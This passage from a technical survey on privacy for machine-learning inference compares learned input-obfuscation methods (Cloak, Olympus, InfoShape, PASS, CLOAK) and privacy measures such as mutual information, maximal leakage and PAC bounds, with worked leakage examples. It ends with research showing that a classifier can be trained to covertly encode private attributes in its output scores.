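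The loss is large partly because mouths appear in different places, so a fixed mask has to leave a large area uncovered. *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection* (Kariyappa, Dia and Qureshi, 2021) uses a small network to choose the noise for each picture. The network computes a weight w between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the service receives w times the original value plus (1 − w) times random noise. In one test, the service classified handwritten digits as below five or not, while an attacker tried to identify the exact digit. When the service was 98% accurate, a trained attacker identified the digit 48% of the time, compared with 97.8% under Cloak.

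Kariyappa and colleagues retrained the provider's classifier along with the mapping, and did the same for Cloak to make the comparison fair. Their result is therefore little evidence of how well the method works when the classifier can't be changed. They expect the provider to train the mapping, and the client or the open-source community to check that it hides what it should. Their noise network uses 5% as much computation as the classifier for the digits and under 0.5% as much for the faces.

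### Attackers that training did not include

Olympus trains its mapping against a simulated attacker, using neither noise nor a bound. The mapping compresses the input through a narrow middle layer and expands it back to full size. For each batch, Olympus first trains the attacker to identify the driver from the transformed pictures. It then trains the mapping, with the classifier fixed, to keep the app's classification loss low while pushing the attacker's output towards equal probability for every driver.

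On the ten-driver dataset, this reduced the attacker's accuracy at naming the driver from 100% to 15.3%, where chance is 10%. The app's accuracy also fell, by up to about 17% across three image datasets. On another of these datasets, attackers did badly even when Raval and colleagues removed the attacker from the mapping's objective. They explain that the features the activity classifier used helped little in recognising people, which is the effect the bottleneck approach is meant to have.

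Raval and colleagues then trained other kinds of attacker on the transformed data. For the drivers, logistic regression and a random forest each reached 20% accuracy, and a support vector machine reached 22%. Accuracy varied much more between attackers on readings from motion sensors worn by four people. A neural network like the one used in training identified the right person 36% of the time, while a random forest did so 68% of the time.

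Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, show why this can happen. Suppose the simulated attacker gives probability q(s|z) to each value of the private attribute. Judged by this attacker, the leak is

H(S) + E[ln q(S|Z)] = I(S;Z) − E[D(p(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z))]

where p(·|z) is the correct probability of each value given the message. The estimate is never higher than the true leak, and it falls whenever the mapping confuses the attacker, whether or not any information has gone. With the variational bound, a poor choice of r makes the leak look too large. With adversarial training, a poor attacker makes it look too small.

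InfoShape has the same weakness. Esfahanizadeh, Wu and colleagues, in *InfoShape*, estimate mutual information with neural networks and put the estimates into a Lagrangian that rewards information about a public label and penalises information about a private one. Their estimator rests on an inequality that holds for any function F with finite averages:

I(S;Z) ≥ E[F(S,Z)] − ln E′[exp F(S,Z)]

The first average is over real pairs of label and message, and E′ is the average over pairs matched at random. A network is trained to find the F that maximizes the right-hand side. A lower bound is reasonable for a quantity one wants to raise, but an encoder can lower the estimate of the private leak without reducing the leak itself, by making a good F hard to find.

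Esfahanizadeh and colleagues tested InfoShape on 10,000 synthetic examples with ten features each. The encoder turned each example into three numbers, and they trained new classifiers on those numbers, so InfoShape does not keep a fixed classifier. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Data | Public label | Private label |
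|---|---|---|
| Noise added | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| InfoShape | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the private label was still partly visible. (The printed objective minimises a sum of two scores that are both higher for better encoders. Anyone who implements it has to reverse the signs.)

Chen and colleagues tested six adversarially trained systems, not including Olympus, on Motion Sense, a set of phone motion recordings from 24 people. The classifier should recognise the activity, and the attacker tries to infer gender. The table covers three of these systems and PASS, Chen and colleagues' own system. It shows the accuracy of the attacker used in training, then that of a new attacker trained on the finished mapping's output.

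| System | Gender, training attacker | Gender, new attacker | Activity, unchanged classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV | 62.8% | 82.8% | 94.6% |
| GAP | 57.0% | 83.3% | 51.8% |
| MaSS | 57.5% | 83.7% | 14.8% |
| PASS | none used | 57.0% | 96.5% |
| (Raw data) | | 98.0% | 97.8% |

Always guessing the more common gender is correct 57.0% of the time. GAP and MaSS look almost perfect when tested only against the attacker they were trained against. Their activity results also depend on retraining the classifier. A classifier trained on MaSS's output reached 94.6% accuracy, but the unchanged classifier was useless.

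### Sending someone else's data

PASS works from a menu. It draws 4,096 samples at random from the training data, and replaces each raw input with one of them. A network turns the raw input x into a list of numbers f(x), and each sample z on the menu has its own learned list g(z). The probability of sending z is

k(z|x) ∝ exp{cos(f(x), g(z))/0.01}

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

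The loss rewards substitutes that have the same useful label as the original, such as "jogging". To protect a private attribute, it spreads the messages for each value of that attribute as widely as possible over the menu. This follows from the variational bound, with S in place of X and a uniform r:

I(S;Z) ≤ ln 4,096 − H(Z|S)

Raising H(Z|S) lowers an upper limit on the leak, so PASS needs no simulated attacker and cannot overfit to one. The new attacker in the table did no better than guessing, even with twice as much training data as PASS. On CelebA, the protection was slightly less complete. An attacker inferred gender correctly 61.3% of the time, compared with 59.4% for guessing and 98.9% on raw pictures.

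These attackers were neural networks, but with a menu an auditor does not have to try other kinds, such as random forests. The receiver sees only which of the 4,096 samples arrived, and with enough data the auditor can count how often each one stands in for a man or a woman. Those frequencies determine how well any attacker could do from one message.

Like the privacy funnel, Chen and colleagues' objective favours a large I(X;Z), which it rewards with weight μ. The drawback of this appears in their test on AudioMNIST, a dataset of digits spoken by 60 people, where PASS had to keep the digit and hide the speaker's gender.

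| Weight on keeping information, μ | Digit recognised | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (their default) | 96.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.05 | 98.9% | 29.2% |
| 0 | 97.4% | 1.7% |

Random guessing would identify the speaker 1.7% of the time. Without the reward, PASS hid the speaker's identity, although nobody had listed it as private, and did not reduce digit accuracy. This is close to what the ideal mapping would do for a deterministic classifier.

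In most of the tests, including this one, the useful classifiers were trained on substituted data. The 96.5% on Motion Sense is the evidence that PASS can work with a deployed classifier. PASS does not use that classifier in training, only the true labels of the menu. An owner could replace these labels with the classifier's answers to 4,096 queries, which would make PASS the menu method for black-box access, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

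The menu itself exposes data, because its samples are recordings of real people and each phone needs a copy of the samples it might send. If Alice's phone sends a stranger's face in place of hers, the stranger should have agreed to it.

### Generating a new input

*CLOAK* (Yang and Ardakanian, 2025), which is unrelated to the 2021 Cloak, generates a substitute instead of choosing one. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until realistic data remain. To save time, the model works on compressed data, with 60 numbers for each stretch of sensor readings.

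Two signals guide the diffusion model. One comes from an encoder trained to give recordings of the same activity similar codes, regardless of who made them. The other comes from a classifier for the private attribute and pushes the output away from the user's true value. The owner can change the strength of either signal without retraining the diffusion model. Training does not involve the deployed classifier, because the output is meant to look like ordinary data with the right activity. This suits a service that nobody can inspect, but the owner cannot control how well the deployed classifier's answers are preserved when those answers are wrong.

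| Dataset | Activity accuracy, raw | Activity accuracy, CLOAK |
|---|---|---|
| MotionSense | 97.47% | 97.20% |
| MobiAct (phone motion) | 98.87% | 98.24% |
| WiFi-HAR (radio signals) | 97.83% | 95.39% |

The classifiers had been trained on raw data. On the radio signals, an earlier diffusion system by Yang and Ardakanian reached only 88.18%.

Yang and Ardakanian's main privacy results use attackers trained on raw data, whose accuracy at inferring gender on MotionSense fell to about 50%. The MotionSense results for GAP and MaSS suggest that this test is easy to pass. Yang and Ardakanian also retrained attackers on the generated data. A convolutional network reached 54% and a Transformer 57%, which they consider slightly above chance. But always guessing the more common gender gave 57% in Chen and colleagues' version of the same dataset, so the attackers may have learned nothing beyond the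 base rate. Protection was weaker for attributes that the owner had not named as private. When gender was the private attribute on MobiAct, an attacker trained on raw data still inferred the user's weight class 8.58 percentage points more often than chance.

None of these systems learned its mapping through queries to the deployed classifier alone.

| System | Classifier in the tests | What the mapping learns from | Needs labels for S |
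|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak (2021) | Fixed | Its gradients, or those of a copy | No |
| Adaptive Noise Injection | Retrained | Joint training | No |
| Olympus | Fixed | Its gradients | Yes |
| InfoShape | New, trained on encoded data | True labels | Yes |
| PASS | Mostly retrained, fixed in one test | True labels | Yes |
| CLOAK (2025) | Fixed | True labels | Yes |

The mappings with the strongest results also need a lot of computation. CLOAK takes 29 milliseconds per stretch of sensor data on a desktop GPU. On a small Nvidia computer made for such devices, it takes about 200 milliseconds, which is just fast enough to keep up with the sensors. CLOAK has 80 million parameters, while the activity classifier it was tested with has about 200,000, so a device that can run CLOAK could run the classifier hundreds of times over.

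## Does low mutual information mean that the data are hidden?

A low I(X;Z) limits what the receiver learns on average, over everyone who might send an input. That average can be tiny even if the mapping reveals some people's inputs completely.

### One person in a thousand

Suppose a million people use a service, each is equally likely to send the next message, and X is the sender's picture. The mapping has a list of 1,000 people. It sends their pictures unchanged and sends a plain grey picture for everyone else. For someone on the list, the receiver's belief moves from one in a million to certainty, a divergence of log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits. For anyone else, the receiver learns only that the sender is not on the list. The average is

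I(X;Z) = 0.001 × 19.93 + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) = 0.021 bits

If Alice is distracted in one frame out of ten, an exact answer from her app reveals 0.469 bits of information. By mutual information, the list is about 22 times more private than a mapping that reveals only the answer.

If the phone sends any sender's raw picture at random one time in a thousand, and the grey picture otherwise, the leak is almost the same, with I(X;Z) equal to 0.020 bits.

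No finite ε gives local differential privacy for the list, because a listed person's picture always arrives when that person is the sender and never arrives when someone else is. A common relaxation lets the guarantee fail by a small probability δ. The lottery satisfies it with δ = 0.001, while the list needs δ = 1, which is no protection. But a mapping that sends only the exact answer also needs δ = 1, because an attentive frame never produces the message "distracted". Differential privacy therefore can't distinguish a mapping that exposes faces from one that reveals only what Alice asked about.

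Maximal leakage can. Xiao and Khisti (2019), in *Maximal Information Leakage based Privacy Preserving Data Disclosure Mechanisms*, explain it through an attacker who guesses. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing Z can multiply the chance of guessing X, or any function of X, correctly:

L(X→Z) = log Σ_z max_x k(z|x)

The list has 1,001 possible messages, and for each message there is some sender who is certain to produce it, so the maximal leakage is log₂ 1,001 = 9.97 bits. The attacker's chance of naming the sender rises from one in a million to 1,001 in a million. A yes-or-no answer has two possible messages and a maximal leakage of 1 bit.

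Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Privacy Aware Learning*, keep mutual information as the measure but require it to be small for every possible distribution of inputs. This requirement rules out the list, which leaks nearly 10 bits if all the senders are on it, but not the lottery, which never leaks more than 0.020 bits.

| Measure | List | Lottery | Exact answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z), bits | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.469 |
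| Largest I(X;Z) for any input distribution, bits | 9.97 | 0.020 | 1 |
| Maximal leakage, bits | 9.97 | 9.97 | 1 |
| Smallest δ at any finite ε | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

Only maximal leakage ranks the answer-only mapping as the safest of the three.

Xiao and Khisti give an example of two mappings in which the one with lower mutual information makes the secret easier to guess. The secret is a random number of 20 binary digits. The first mapping sends the number if it is even and sends 1 otherwise. Its mutual information with the secret is 10.5 bits, and an attacker can guess the whole number correctly half the time. The second mapping always sends the last 11 digits. Its mutual information is 11 bits, but the attacker is right only one time in 512. Maximal leakage is about 19 bits for the first mapping and 11 bits for the second.

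An owner who trains with an I(X;Z) penalty can still check the worst case afterwards. If the set of possible messages is finite, she can compute maximal leakage from the highest probability that any input gives to each message. She can test only the inputs she has, so the check could miss a person whose data are exposed but are not among those inputs. For continuous messages, Xiao and Khisti train the network with an approximation of maximal leakage, and report privacy as good as or better than that of earlier methods based on mutual information.

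### What a budget in bits does guarantee

A bound on I(X;Z) does limit every attacker's average success. If X is one of M equally likely values and e is the probability that the attacker's best guess is wrong, Fano's inequality states that

H(X|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

The left side is log₂ M − I(X;Z), so when the leak is small, an attacker must often be wrong. With a million possible senders and a leak of 3.32 bits, 16.61 bits of uncertainty remain, and e must be at least 0.797. No attacker can name the sender correctly more than 20.3% of the time, regardless of computing power.

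This limit is close to the best possible. A phone that sends the raw picture one time in six and a grey one otherwise leaks 3.32 bits, and the receiver identifies the sender 16.7% of the time. A phone that instead sends a stock picture for each of ten equally common labels also leaks 3.32 bits, but the receiver identifies the sender only one time in 100,000. An owner who reports only the number of bits therefore hasn't said which case applies.

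The guarantee also depends on what the attacker already knows. As with the ten drivers, 3.32 bits can be enough to identify someone from a short list. If side information W about the sender carries no information about the mapping's own random choices, it can't raise the average leak: I(X;Z|W) ≤ I(X;Z). But the attacker starts out knowing more, and particular facts can make the leak much larger than the average. For a receiver who learns that the sender is on the list of 1,000, the leak rises from 0.021 bits to 9.97.

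PAC privacy (for "probably approximately correct") extends Fano's inequality to any definition of a successful attack. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, use it to protect a training set, but the inequality holds for any secret X. Let s₀ be the best success rate without the message and s the success rate with it. Then, in nats,

s ln(s/s₀) + (1−s) ln((1−s)/(1−s₀)) ≤ I(X;Z)

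When X is uniformly distributed and success means naming it exactly, this bound is Fano's inequality again. For an attribute that half the population has, a leak of 0.25 nats limits the attacker's success rate to 83.8%, and a leak of about 0.001 nats limits it to 52.2%. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives a looser but simpler bound, s − s₀ ≤ √(I/2), so a leak of 0.01 nats raises the success rate by at most about 7 percentage points.

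Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, criticise earlier work for using mutual information as a privacy metric without relating it to any concrete definition of privacy. The PAC inequality provides that relation, but it requires an upper limit on the true leak, which an estimate does not give.

### Infinite leaks and unreliable estimates

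Suppose X is a number between 0 and 1 with unlimited digits, and the phone sends Z = X/1000. The receiver can multiply Z by 1,000 and recover as many digits of X as they like. Each binary digit carries up to one bit, so I(X;Z) is infinite. It is also infinite for most neural networks that turn continuous inputs into continuous messages without adding noise. Kolchinsky and colleagues therefore advise using noisy or rounded mappings when the variables are continuous. Computers round numbers, which makes the mutual information finite but partly dependent on the number format. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers can lower it without hiding anything an attacker would care about.

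Samragh and colleagues avoid the problem in their derivation by replacing mutual information with entropy. Their mapping adds no noise, so the features z determine the message z′, H(z′|z) is zero, and I(z′;z) = H(z′). This is correct for rounded numbers. But they then treat the features as Gaussian and use ½ ln(2πeσ²), which is differential entropy, a different quantity for continuous variables. Differential entropy changes with the scale of measurement, so dividing a number by 1,000 lowers its differential entropy by 6.9 nats, even though the receiver can undo the division.

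This affects the part of the method that shrinks the last coefficient. In the earlier example with singular values 3, 0.1 and 0 and a distortion budget of 0.2, take the input (1, 3, 5). The phone deletes the 5, which the server never uses. It can't delete the 3 within the budget, so it shrinks the 3 by 0.2/0.1 = 2 and sends 1. The server has the budget and the weights, so it can add 2 and recover the 3. By the Gaussian formula, shrinking coefficients reduces the information sent, but here it lowers fidelity without hiding anything.

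Most networks are too complicated for mutual information to be calculated with a formula, so researchers estimate it from samples, often with a second neural network. Many of these estimators give lower bounds, but a privacy claim needs an upper bound, because a mapping that leaks everything also leaks "at least 0.05 nats".

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that such bounds can also be far too low. If a procedure computes a lower bound from N samples and is valid with 99% probability for any distribution, then with at least 96% probability the bound it returns is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. For 60,000 samples, this limit is 27 nats, or 39 bits. Alice's raw pictures can hold up to 38,400 bits, so the procedure could return 39 bits for a phone that sends them unchanged.

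The reason resembles the birthday problem. A sample of 60,000 pictures with no repeats could come from a source of several billion pictures or from a far larger one. Since we can't tell which from the sample alone, a cautious lower bound has to allow for the smaller source, whose entropy is about 2 ln N.

McAllester and Stratos also examine the inequality that InfoShape's estimator uses. The inequality includes the average of an exponential. Rare events can dominate this average, and a sample will usually miss them. MINE, a widely used neural estimator, uses the same inequality, and McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit in terms of sample size. Certifying I nats takes about e^I samples, which is more than 10⁴³ for 100 nats.

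McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as a difference between two entropies. In their tests, this method gave realistic values for large leaks, but its estimates are not guaranteed to be either upper or lower bounds on the true value. An owner could use such an estimate, or one like Cloak's reported 85% reduction, to compare designs, but neither proves that the data are private.

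The owner can obtain an upper bound on the mutual information by restricting the mapping, either to use noise with a known distribution or to choose from a fixed set of messages. The owner can defend such a bound, but both restrictions leave less freedom in the design.

### Sending the same thing again

So far, the budget has covered a single message. Suppose a pixel's value is Gaussian with variance 1, and the phone adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance 12.5 each time it sends a frame. The pixel shows the dashboard, which doesn't change, so the receiver can average the messages. After n messages, the noise in the average has variance 12.5/n, and the total leak is ½ ln(1 + n/12.5) nats.

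| Messages | Total leak, nats | Typical error of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 3.34 | 0.04 |

At 30 frames a second, the phone sends 10,000 messages in less than six minutes. It could draw the noise once and reuse it whenever the same picture comes up. But frames taken a second apart differ slightly, so the phone would have to detect which parts of the scene are the same.

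An exact label-only mapping doesn't have this problem. The same frame always gets the same label, and the choice of stock picture depends only on that label, so a thousand messages about one frame reveal no more than the first. If the phone alters labels at random, the receiver can average out the alterations over repeated messages, but still learns only the label. For example, if two labels are equally common and the phone keeps the original label 60% of the time, one message leaks 0.03 bits, but a majority vote over 101 messages about the same frame recovers the original about 98% of the time.

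Repetition is more dangerous when the receiver can choose the questions. Zhu and colleagues consider an adversary who picks each query after seeing the earlier replies. Suppose the query is "Is the sender Alice?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. With a million equally likely senders, the reply has a variance of one in a million. By the PAC noise formula, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.007 keeps the leak below 0.01 nats. But if earlier replies have narrowed the sender to Alice or her sister, the same noise leaves the reply close to 0 or 1, which identifies the sender and leaks 0.69 nats.

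As *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* explains, noise set for the original distribution protects only against an adversary who has observed nothing. Zhu and colleagues instead update the distribution and recompute the noise after each reply. In the example, the standard deviation rises from 0.007 to 3.5. They prove that the total leak is at most the sum of the per-query budgets, however the adversary chooses the queries. With a budget of 2⁻³² nats per query, a million queries leak at most 0.00023 nats, and an attacker can correctly tell whether a given record was in the training set at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

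One way to keep track of the distribution is to evaluate each query on every candidate training set. A phone can't do this for every possible picture, but it could for a secret with few possible values, such as which of ten people is driving.

### Attackers who know more

A test against one attacker gives only a lower bound on the risk. In the PASS experiments, several mappings that blocked the attacker used in training failed to block a new one.

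In *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020) compress US census records using a variational bound, without training against an attacker. They give the decoder the person's gender, so the compressed record doesn't need to include it. They then test the compressed records against a random forest attacker, which was not used in training.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Estimated I(S;Z) |
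|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | 60–64% | 0.01–0.08 |
| PPVAE | 79–93% | 0.29–0.63 |
| VFAE | 81–95% | 0.28–0.44 |

The two earlier methods clearly leak. The result for the new method is harder to interpret, because always guessing the more common gender would be right 67% of the time. An attacker that does worse than that is poor, so its failure is weak evidence of privacy. The mutual information estimates don't rule out a better attacker. By the PAC inequality, a leak of 0.08, in either bits or nats, allows more than 80% accuracy when the base rate is 67%. The true leak may also be larger, because MINE, which produced these estimates, aims for a lower bound.

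Knowing the data's distribution also helps an attacker. Maeng and colleagues tested this on synthetic Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 0.05, using an encoder that multiplies the data by a random matrix and adds noise. An older bound on reconstruction error assumes an unbiased attacker, whose guesses are right on average for every input. An attacker who used the data's distribution had a lower error than this bound. For example, if the bound on mean squared error is 0.01, an attacker who ignores the encoder's output and always guesses the average input has an error of 0.0025.

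An owner also should not rely on keeping the mapping secret. Maeng and colleagues point out that secret encoders can become vulnerable once an attacker has seen enough inputs paired with their encodings.

### Non-invertible is not the same as private

Samuelson (2026), an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, argues in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* that an encoding can protect data because inverting it is "logically impossible". The data owner runs an encoder that compresses each record to a few numbers. A model trained on those numbers runs elsewhere, so the method does not work with an unchanged classifier. On MNIST, two numbers per digit were enough for 98.61% accuracy.

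The central theorem is sound. If the inputs fill a region of a high-dimensional space, any continuous function that maps them to fewer dimensions must give some different inputs the same output, so it has no exact inverse. But deleting one pixel out of 4,800 on the phone also meets the theorem's conditions, and anyone could still recognise Alice from the other 4,799.

Samuelson then uses Fano's inequality to show that the probability of error is above zero, but it could still be one in a billion. For an attacker who knows the encoder, the paper gives the chance of reconstruction as about 1 in 2^(32D), where D is the number of input features. That is the chance of guessing D random 32-bit numbers without seeing any message. In the one-pixel example, the attacker has at most 256 grey levels to choose from, and neighbouring pixels make some far more likely than others.

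Samuelson argues that if an attacker doesn't know the encoder, the input could have any number of dimensions, so the uncertainty is infinite and the chance of reconstruction is exactly zero. Neither conclusion follows. If each extra dimension adds 32 bits of uncertainty but each number of dimensions is half as likely as the one before, the average is only 64 bits. And a secret can have infinite entropy while taking one value half the time, so an attacker who always guesses that value is right half the time.

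The paper also reports that the encoding is 98.98% smaller than the picture. But the encoding's two numbers still take up 64 bits, and 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a unique ID.

Samuelson trained decoders on matched pairs of encodings and raw records from eight datasets. None did significantly better than guessing the average record. On MNIST, this failure mainly reflects a weak decoder, since a competent one should have done at least somewhat better. The two numbers in each encoding identify the digit almost every time, and guessing the average picture of that digit gives a smaller error than guessing the average of all digits.

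Attacks on single attributes did better. They inferred whether an MNIST digit was odd with accuracy 35 percentage points above the baseline, and whether a Fashion-MNIST clothing item was an upper-body garment with accuracy 40 points above the baseline, or nearly 100%. Both attributes follow from the class that the model has to predict, so even an ideal label-only message would reveal them. Samuelson found no significant leak in the other six datasets, but acknowledges that attribute inference remains possible without inversion. This matters more to Alice than the theorem does, because a company can learn who she is without reconstructing her picture.

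### Bounds that hold for every attacker

Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of messages changes when the input changes slightly. Suppose the mapping applies a smooth network and then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its d inputs. The Fisher information matrix is JᵀJ/σ², and the average of its diagonal entries is called dFIL. For any attacker, including one who knows the input distribution, Maeng and colleagues prove that

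mean squared error ≥ 1 / (E[dFIL] + P)

where P measures how much the distribution alone gives away. *InfoDecom* gives the noise needed for a chosen dFIL, which is σ = √(Tr(JᵀJ)/(d × dFIL)), where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Halving dFIL therefore takes about 41% more noise.

Hwang and colleagues tighten the bound by treating each direction separately instead of averaging the Fisher information first. The example with singular values 3, 0.1 and 0, in which the three inputs are independent standard normal numbers, shows how much this matters for fidelity. The last column gives the chance that noise reverses the sign of the server's first result when the first input is 1.

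| Noise, σ | Maeng and colleagues' bound | Hwang and colleagues' bound | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.50 | almost never |
| 1.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 4% |

To guarantee an error of 0.5 with the older bound, the owner needs 17 times as much noise, and the extra noise makes the server's result worse. With the newer bound, which is exact in this case, the small amount of noise is enough.

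Still, 0.5 is an average over three inputs. At σ = 0.1, the attacker's squared error is about 0.001 on the first input, 0.5 on the second and 1 on the third. The bound also has to be an average over people, because for any one picture there is an attack that outputs that picture without looking at the message. Both versions need an estimate of the data's distribution, and Maeng and colleagues warn that the bound can be wrong if the estimate understates what an attacker knows.

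A face may still be recognisable when the squared error is large. Hwang and colleagues extend their bound to LPIPS, a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. Maeng and colleagues leave attacks that infer a property of the input to future work.

*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) converts Fisher information into a Shannon quantity and presents it as the certainty of the strongest adversary. The conversion relies on the bound for unbiased attackers, so a real attacker who knows what typical inputs look like can be stronger than this adversary.

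PAC privacy covers any kind of attack, including inferring a property. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) states the definition for a user who generates data X and sends M(X) to an adversary, which is Alice's situation. If M is deterministic and outputs a single number with variance v, adding Gaussian noise of variance v/(2B) limits the leak to B nats. The owner can estimate v by running M on sample inputs, without knowing how M works.

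How much accuracy the noise removes depends on what M does. Zhu and colleagues kept 87.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 while limiting leakage to 2⁻³² nats per query. This was possible because a prediction barely changes when the training data change slightly, so a little noise hides the training data. But Alice wants to protect the input, and a useful answer has to change with the input.

Suppose M outputs +1 for a distracted frame and −1 for an attentive one, and the two are equally common. The phone adds the noise to M's output and sends a stock picture that matches the sign of the result.

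| Budget B, nats | Cap on guessing any 50–50 attribute | Label kept with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.693 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 76% |
| 0.001 | 52% | 52% |

The cap applies to the answer too, since being distracted is a 50–50 attribute, so no mapping can hold every such attribute to 52% and still give Alice useful warnings. Altering labels at random reaches the cap exactly, and no method can do better. At 0.25 nats, random alteration keeps 84% of labels, compared with 76% for Gaussian noise. Hwang and colleagues cite a similar negative result for differential privacy and add that nobody has tested PAC bounds for encodings against realistic attacks.

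Disguising inputs also makes them less useful for training. Suppose n people each send d disguised numbers to a party that wants to fit a model. Duchi and colleagues show that limiting the leak to I* per person reduces the effective sample size from n to about nI*/d. With a limit of 0.1 and 100 numbers each, a million people are roughly as useful as a thousand whose data aren't disguised.

An owner who accepts that the receiver will learn the answer can choose to limit only the excess information, I(X;Z|Y). The PAC inequality still holds if s₀ is the success rate of an attacker who already knows the answer. An excess of 0.01 nats then raises any attack's success rate by at most 7 percentage points above what the answer alone allows. Limiting the excess does not limit fidelity. The variational bound also applies, with a separate reference distribution r for each answer.

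## What can the receiver still learn from the outputs that are kept?

Limiting the excess information still leaves the answer, which can itself reveal something private. Suppose Alice and her sister each drive half the time. The classifier calls Alice distracted in one frame out of ten and her sister in four out of ten. If S is the driver, the joint probabilities are:

| Driver | Distracted | Attentive |
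|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Her sister | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If the phone sends stock pictures and keeps every label, a "distracted" label raises the probability that Alice's sister is driving from 50% to 80%, and an "attentive" label lowers it to 40%. H(Y) is 0.811 bits and H(Y|S) is 0.720 bits, so I(S;Y), the information a label gives about who is driving, is 0.091 bits. A receiver who always guesses the more likely driver is right 65% of the time.

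No mapping that keeps every answer can leak less. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, prove that if Z keeps all the information about Y, the least it can reveal about S is I(S;Y). The lower bound takes one line. If Z determines Y, a receiver who has Z gains nothing from also having Y, so

I(S;Z) = I(S;Y,Z) = I(S;Y) + I(S;Z|Y) ≥ I(S;Y)

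Stock pictures reach this limit because they make I(S;Z|Y) zero. (The printed proof misapplies the chain rule at one step, but the theorem is correct.)

One frame leaks only 0.091 bits, but the leak adds up over a trip with the same driver. Given twenty frames far enough apart to be independent, a receiver who guesses the sister whenever five or more are labeled distracted is right about 95% of the time.

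Learned mappings can leak much more than the limit. Zhao and colleagues used US census records, with income above or below $50,000 as Y and gender as S, which gives a limit of 0.037 bits. An ordinary neural network's representation revealed 0.216 bits about income and 0.092 about gender, and adversarial training reduced these to 0.202 and 0.068. Both representations therefore leaked more about gender than the full income label would have, while carrying only about a quarter of the label's 0.80 bits. Some of the missing income information was never available, because a census record doesn't fully determine income. A deployed deterministic classifier doesn't have this problem, because its input determines its output.

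### Labels and scores

How much the receiver can learn depends on whether the output is a label or a score. Suppose the classifier returns a score for "distracted", and the sister's sunglasses shift it slightly. Distracted frames score 0.91 for Alice and 0.93 for her sister, and attentive frames score 0.12 and 0.13. The label still leaks 0.091 bits about who is driving, but the score leaks the full bit because all four values differ. If the scores are rounded to one decimal place, both sisters get 0.9 for distracted frames and 0.1 for attentive ones, and the leak falls back to 0.091 bits.

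In general, the scores determine the label and the picture determines the scores, so

I(S;label) ≤ I(S;scores) ≤ I(S;X)

Ten scores that add up to 1 contain nine free numbers, which can hold up to 288 bits at 32 bits each. Giving each of 60,000 pictures its own list of scores takes only 16 bits. Even scores limited to whole tenths allow 92,378 different lists, or 16.5 bits, whereas a single label chosen from ten carries at most 3.32 bits.

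If almost every picture produces a different list of scores, the list in principle identifies the picture. H(Y) is then close to H(X), so the phone must reveal nearly all the information in the picture to preserve the scores exactly. An owner who needs only the label should therefore not train a mapping to reproduce the scores.

Ordinary classifiers seem to use little of this capacity. In *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021) trained a smile detector on CelebA, then trained a second network to infer other attributes from the detector's two raw scores. The second network predicted whether the mouth was open with 79.6% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% from the smile label alone. Its accuracy on gender was 68.2%, compared with about 67% from always guessing the more common gender. A stronger attack might infer more from the same scores.

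### A classifier that hides a message in its scores

Malekzadeh and colleagues also asked what happens if the provider wants the scores to leak additional information. The provider supplies a classifier for an agreed attribute and later sees its scores. Users may run the classifier on their own devices, inspect its parameters, and hide the picture and all intermediate results. The provider can still train the classifier so that its scores are accurate for the agreed attribute and also encode a second one, which the provider then decodes.

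The table shows how often the provider could infer a private attribute from a smile detector's raw scores.

| Private attribute | Ordinary detector | Detector trained to leak | Separate classifier for the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open | 79.6% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Gender | 68.2% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 61.0% | 88.6% | 88.9% |
| Wavy hair | 57.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The leaking detectors were right about smiles 91.8% to 92.4% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary detector, so nobody could have spotted the leak from their accuracy. In effect, the provider could run a second classifier on pictures it never received.

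The provider could still infer gender 96.0% of the time when the only output released was a single number, the probability of a smile. Smile accuracy was 91.6%. The attack was harder when the private attribute had more values than the agreed one. On UTKFace, which has 23,705 faces, the provider could infer race, in five categories, 72.5% of the time from the raw scores of a classifier for two age groups, compared with 44.7% for an ordinary classifier. When the classifier released probabilities instead, the provider could infer race 53.8% of the time, and accuracy on age fell by about one percentage point.

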